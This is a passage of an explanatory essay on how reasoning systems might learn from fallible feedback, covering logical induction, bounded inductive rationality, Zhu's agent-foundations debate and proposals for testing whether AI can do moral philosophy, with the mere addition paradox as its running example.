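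### Feedback that nobody fully trusts

Philosophers mostly test a moral theory against their own considered judgements. If a theory has an unacceptable consequence in some case, they revise the theory or, less often, their judgement of the case, until the two fit together. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

This method can't be represented by a deductive process, which treats every judgement as final. A person who finds all four claims compelling would add them all to it, which would immediately leave no plausible worlds. The judgements have to count as evidence but remain open to correction.

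In *Learning Normativity*, Demski uses language as an example of this kind of learning. There are right and wrong ways to use English, but no perfectly reliable source of information about them. Native speakers make mistakes, dictionaries contain errors, and linguists have never written down all the rules. A child who only copied what people say would copy their mistakes too. Yet nearly every child learns the language, and people can often recognise a mistake they have just made. Demski wants a theory of learning in which any piece of feedback may be wrong, including feedback about how to interpret feedback.

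Demski's first attempt at such a system only partly succeeded. It could accept corrections at every level, but it could not reinterpret earlier corrections if it later found a better way to understand its teachers. Ethics often requires such reinterpretation. For example, someone who has always disliked Z may decide that they were picturing miserable lives instead of lives barely worth living, and so were judging a different case.

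Demski has also suggested that logical induction could describe how fallible judgements affect each other. We can think of the deductive process as a trader with unlimited money, who buys every proved sentence until its price is 1. A philosophical intuition is like a trader with less money, who pushes a price up or down but can't hold it there if other traders bet enough against it.

A small example shows how this might work. Suppose that each of the four claims has its own intuition-trader, who orders w × (0.90 − p) shares when the price is p. The number w is the strength of the intuition, and this person's intuitions have strengths of 6 for Transitivity, 3 for Levelling, 2 for Quality and 1 for Mere Addition. On their own, these traders would push every price to 0.90. A fifth trader, who knows only logic, sells equal numbers of shares in all four claims whenever the prices add up to more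 than 3. The orders balance when the fifth trader sells 0.3 of a share in each, at these prices:

- Transitivity 0.85
- Levelling 0.80
- Quality 0.75
- Mere Addition 0.60

The weakest intuition is revised the most, as in ordinary reflective equilibrium. But if another person's intuitions have a strength of 1 for Quality and 2 for Mere Addition, those two prices swap. The two people agree about the logic and find the same four claims intuitive, but they disagree about which is most likely to be false. Each person's prices reflect the relative strengths of their intuitions. In mathematics, proofs eventually make the starting strengths irrelevant, but there may be nothing that does this in population ethics.

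Reflecting for longer does not obviously help. If a share in Quality pays 1 dollar when you still accept Quality after ten more years of thought, its price predicts your future opinion, and self-trust alone doesn't make that opinion true. Letting the market settle its own bets would be worse. Suppose a share in Quality pays whatever the market charges for Quality 1,000 days later. If the price never changes, each share pays back exactly its price and no trader gains anything, whether that price is 5 cents or 98 cents.

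### Learning from rewards

People often learn what to do without first settling what is true. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of such learning that does not use proofs as feedback. In each of a series of decisions, an agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

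The agent compares itself with a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational, in the sense that Oesterheld and colleagues propose, if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. If e<sub>t</sub> is its estimate and r<sub>t</sub> its reward in round t, the average of e<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub> over all rounds so far must not stay above zero by any fixed amount, or keep returning there.
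- It has a good reason for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent must test the hypothesis by following its advice again and again, and the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests must fall without limit on the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a certain reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the certain option and predicts a reward of 0.6. Its prediction is always exactly right, so its record stays at zero and never gives the agent a reason to reject it. The agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6 from some round on. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must also receive at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, choosing them yields only 0.5 on average, so it has to take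 the 0.6 nearly every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. The hypothesis with the highest bid decides what the agent does, pays the amount it promised, and keeps the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to infinity, so none is excluded for good. The method resembles the market in a logical inductor, except that rewards take the place of proofs.

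Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between creating A and creating Z. If its reward is total welfare divided by 3,000 billion, A gives a reward of 0.33 and Z gives 1, so the agent learns to create Z. If its reward is average welfare divided by 100, A gives 1 and Z gives 0.03, so it learns to create A. Whoever designed the reward has already sided with Ruth or Paul. The agent's estimates predict the reward, and it may have no belief about whether Quality is true.

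A person who gives up Transitivity can lose money through a series of exchanges that each seem acceptable. Suppose they start with a ticket for A+ and pay a cent to exchange it for Z, which seems better. They pay another cent to exchange Z for A, which seems better still. They then accept A+ in exchange for A, since A+ is not worse, and end up with their original ticket and two cents less. They would have kept the two cents by refusing every exchange. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if one option always guarantees at least some reward, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent eventually earns at least as much on average. An agent whose reward is the money it keeps will therefore learn to stop repeating the cycle. But it can do this by refusing any one of the three exchanges, or all of them, so what it learns doesn't favour Ruth over Paul.

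In real life, much of the reward for a moral opinion is how other people respond to it, and those people are learning too. Oesterheld and colleagues show that two of their agents playing a game against each other can converge to almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee alone. Suppose that both agents earn 1 when they give the same verdict on Z and 0 when they differ. Neither can guarantee itself more than 0, so they may learn to agree that Z is better than A or that it is worse. Two communities that each reward agreement could therefore arrive at opposite moral views.

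Oesterheld and colleagues don't offer their theory as an account of moral truth. They say no theory could tell us in practice what odds to accept on a claim such as Goldbach's conjecture. They also leave open whether their conditions can be strengthened to make an agent's beliefs coherent.

### Stuck in error forever

All these sources of feedback are relevant to an argument that began in 2018, when Alex Zhu published *My take on agent foundations*. "Agent foundations" is MIRI's name for its research on the theory of reasoning and decision-making, which produced logical induction. Zhu thinks that the criterion matters much more than the algorithm, and that meeting it is "a necessary AND sufficient condition" for never getting permanently stuck in what the post calls an epistemic pit. The idea is that an error that lasts forever leaves a pattern in the prices, from which a trader can profit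 without limit. If so, we could tell whether a way of reasoning avoids permanent error just by checking whether it meets the criterion.

Ruth and Paul are a counterexample to the claim of sufficiency. If there is a truth about whether Z is worse than A, one of them is badly wrong, and a logical inductor could keep either one's prices forever. Zhu could reply that neither is wrong because there is no such truth, but that is a substantial claim about ethics. The same problem also arises for the consistency of arithmetic, where it is much harder to deny that there is a truth.

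Zhu's claim that the criterion is necessary is also doubtful. A market that always posts a logical inductor's limit prices fails the criterion, yet it prices every theorem correctly from the start, so it is hard to say what error it is stuck in. The claim is more plausible if it covers only errors that the deductive process would eventually expose.

A commenter raised a different objection, that research on logical uncertainty improves rationality in general but contributes to neither philosophical nor metaphilosophical competence. Metaphilosophical competence means being good at metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how people do it or a machine might do it. The commenter thinks that even if MIRI solved every problem on its agenda, it still could not build an AI that was good at philosophy.

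Zhu answered that the three abilities probably blend into each other, so that enough of one gives you the others. The hardest step is from rationality to philosophical competence, and Zhu defends it by comparing philosophy to science. In philosophy, the data are our intuitions about what a concept should mean, and the hypotheses are definitions or principles meant to fit them. In logical induction, for example, the desiderata are the data, and the criterion is a hypothesis that fits most of them. On this view, philosophy differs from ordinary science mainly because its data are few and very noisy.

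This description fits work on the mere addition paradox fairly well. Total and average utilitarianism each fit three of the four intuitions. So does a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount, say 5, from each person's welfare before adding the results. On that view A is worth 950 billion, Z is worth −2,000 billion and A+ is worth −3,010 billion, so only Mere Addition fails.

Since the theories are tied, we look for more data. Suppose that we must add either the 990 billion people at 1 or 100 million people in agony, at −100, to population A. The first choice lowers the average to 1.99, while the second lowers it only to about 98, so average utilitarianism ranks the second choice higher. So does the critical-level view, because the second choice lowers its total by 10.5 billion instead of 3,960 billion. Nearly everybody finds it absurd to prefer creating people in agony to creating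 people whose lives are worth living. Total utilitarianism avoids this result, which is an argument in its favour.

But Paul doesn't have to accept it as decisive. He can look for another theory that avoids both results, or decide that the Repugnant Conclusion is worse than this one. Ruth and Paul disagree partly about how much each intuition should count.

The commenter makes the same point more generally in answering Zhu, by asking where the intuitions come from. People have different intuitions, and having good ones seems to be an important part of being good at philosophy, but rationality doesn't obviously supply them. Zhu attributes the lack of agreement about the data to widespread confusion, and expects that a sufficiently rational AI would experience philosophy as a kind of science. The commenter instead thinks philosophy is circular, because philosophers share no foundations and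 so anyone can reject a theory by rejecting its assumptions. Other disciplines tend to pass to philosophy exactly the questions for which this is true.

The commenter also doubts that the link between the abilities holds in the other direction. Someone might discover a method for doing philosophy that takes too long for them to use. A robot might work out what it would be rational to do and announce it through a loudspeaker, without changing anything else it does.

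Logical induction supports the commenter on the main point, because an inductor can satisfy the criterion and still depend on its starting weights for questions where it gets no feedback. But the dispute over the word "sufficient" may matter less than it seems. According to another reply to Zhu, the main purpose of the research was to understand what good reasoning is, rather than to certify particular systems, and a theory can serve that purpose without covering ethics. That understanding is needed before anyone builds a powerful reasoner, much as engineers need to understand orbits before they build a rocket.

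### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The argument has become more practical as AI systems have improved. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on metaphilosophy for many years, asked why almost nobody else was trying to ensure that AI would be good at philosophy. In June 2026, the research organisation Forethought published an interview with Dai, partly about whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will lag dangerously behind their skill in mathematics, science and programming.

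Matthew Adelstein, writing under the pseudonym Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He argues, among other things, that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and we became able to do philosophy anyway. He thinks we know, for example, that average utilitarianism is false, though Paul would dispute this example. If general intelligence gave us such knowledge as a side effect, it might do the same for AI.

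The essay's most promising proposal, from Carl Shulman, is a way to choose between methods of reasoning when nobody can check their conclusions. Developers would train several very capable AIs with different "epistemic constitutions". One might put more weight on intuitions, another on simplicity, and a third on judgements about particular cases instead of general principles. The developers would then test the AIs on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would put the philosophical questions to the AI whose constitution did best, and people would trust its answers.

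A logical inductor already does something like this. A trader can risk more as it wins more, so one that has earned 1,000 dollars by predicting digits of π can risk that money on Quality. Traders that succeed on checkable questions thus gain influence over the price of an uncheckable one. However, for every trader that predicts digits well and buys Quality, the algorithm's list contains another that predicts digits identically and sells Quality. Both earn the same amount, so their records give no reason to prefer one to the other. Their positions on the list determine which has more influence.

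Shulman's proposal has a better chance because the constitutions are general rules, which apply to both ethics and physics. Ruth trusts general principles over her reaction to Z, while Paul does the opposite, and other fields offer plenty of conflicts between a principle and a case. But the right way to resolve these conflicts depends on the field. One counterexample refutes a principle in mathematics, whereas in physics it is often better to keep the principle. When an experiment in 2011 seemed to show particles travelling faster than light, most physicists trusted relativity, and the cause turned out to include a badly connected cable. A test on both subjects would reward an AI for recognizing when to keep the principle, but we would still need to know whether a reaction to Z is more like a mathematical counterexample or a faulty measurement.

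Bentham's Bulldog recognises that the right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for others, and that in ethics, reaching the right conclusion may require starting with the right intuition. He replies that if the plan fails, it is hard to see what else could assure us that an AI had the right answers. Commenters on the essay at Forethought question this reply. One argues that if we know how philosophy differs from the checkable subjects, we can try to adjust for the difference by careful reasoning. Another suggests that the test include philosophical questions on which we are already confident. The first commenter answers that epistemology involves more than learning from examples labelled right and wrong. We can also ask whether the rules an AI follows are plausible in themselves, and we need some method for deciding which philosophical answers to label as right.

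The essay's other proposal does not need an answer key. It assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their arguments rather than their conclusions, developers would use the grades to build better AIs, and those AIs would grade the next generation. At each stage the graders would have to judge work slightly better than their own. One commenter on the essay finds the basic assumption far from obvious, and Forethought describes the researcher Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein, as sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Adelstein also considers a deeper problem, that the ideal defender of Kant might be exactly as skilled as the ideal utilitarian. Better grading would then improve both Ruth and Paul without resolving their disagreement.

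Adelstein would put most trust in conclusions on which several AIs and several methods agree. Agreement among AIs is stronger evidence when their mistakes are independent. If three AIs each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If all three learned their moral intuitions from the same human writing and always make the same mistakes, it is right only 70% of the time. Adelstein expects AIs to pick up many of our intuitions from that writing. He counts this in their favour, but it also makes their agreement less informative.

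Some people reject the assumption that philosophy proceeds by thought alone. One commenter on Adelstein's essay points out that we believe stars still exist after they leave the observable universe, although nobody can check, because we have a well-tested physical theory in which the edge of the observable universe has no special importance. The commenter thinks ethics works the same way. Under Dai's post, another commenter argues that people reason badly in long abstract chains, and that founding a company would do more to clear up their own philosophical confusions than thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and who had succeeded this way. The commenter replied that people normally learn through contact with reality, so the burden of proof is on those who want to do without it. But the commenter's examples, such as learning why people do things,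 are questions that observation can answer.

Observation can bear on the paradox indirectly, by showing that an intuition is unreliable. Adelstein notes that people often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. Suppose psychologists found that our dislike of Z is just as strong whether Z contains a trillion people or a quadrillion, and that the same people make similar mistakes about large numbers when there is a right answer. We might then lower the strength of Quality in the earlier example from 2 to 1. Its price would fall from 0.75 to 0.66, and the price of Mere Addition would rise from 0.60 to 0.66. Such research is the best prospect for making skill on checkable questions count in ethics, because it tests the source of a judgement rather than the judgement itself.

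Paul can reply that ignoring size is a mistake when people estimate the cost of a flood or the number of stars in a galaxy, because the right answer depends on size. But Paul thinks that no number of lives like those in Z could be better than A. If so, someone whose opinion of Z stays the same as Z grows is not making a mistake.
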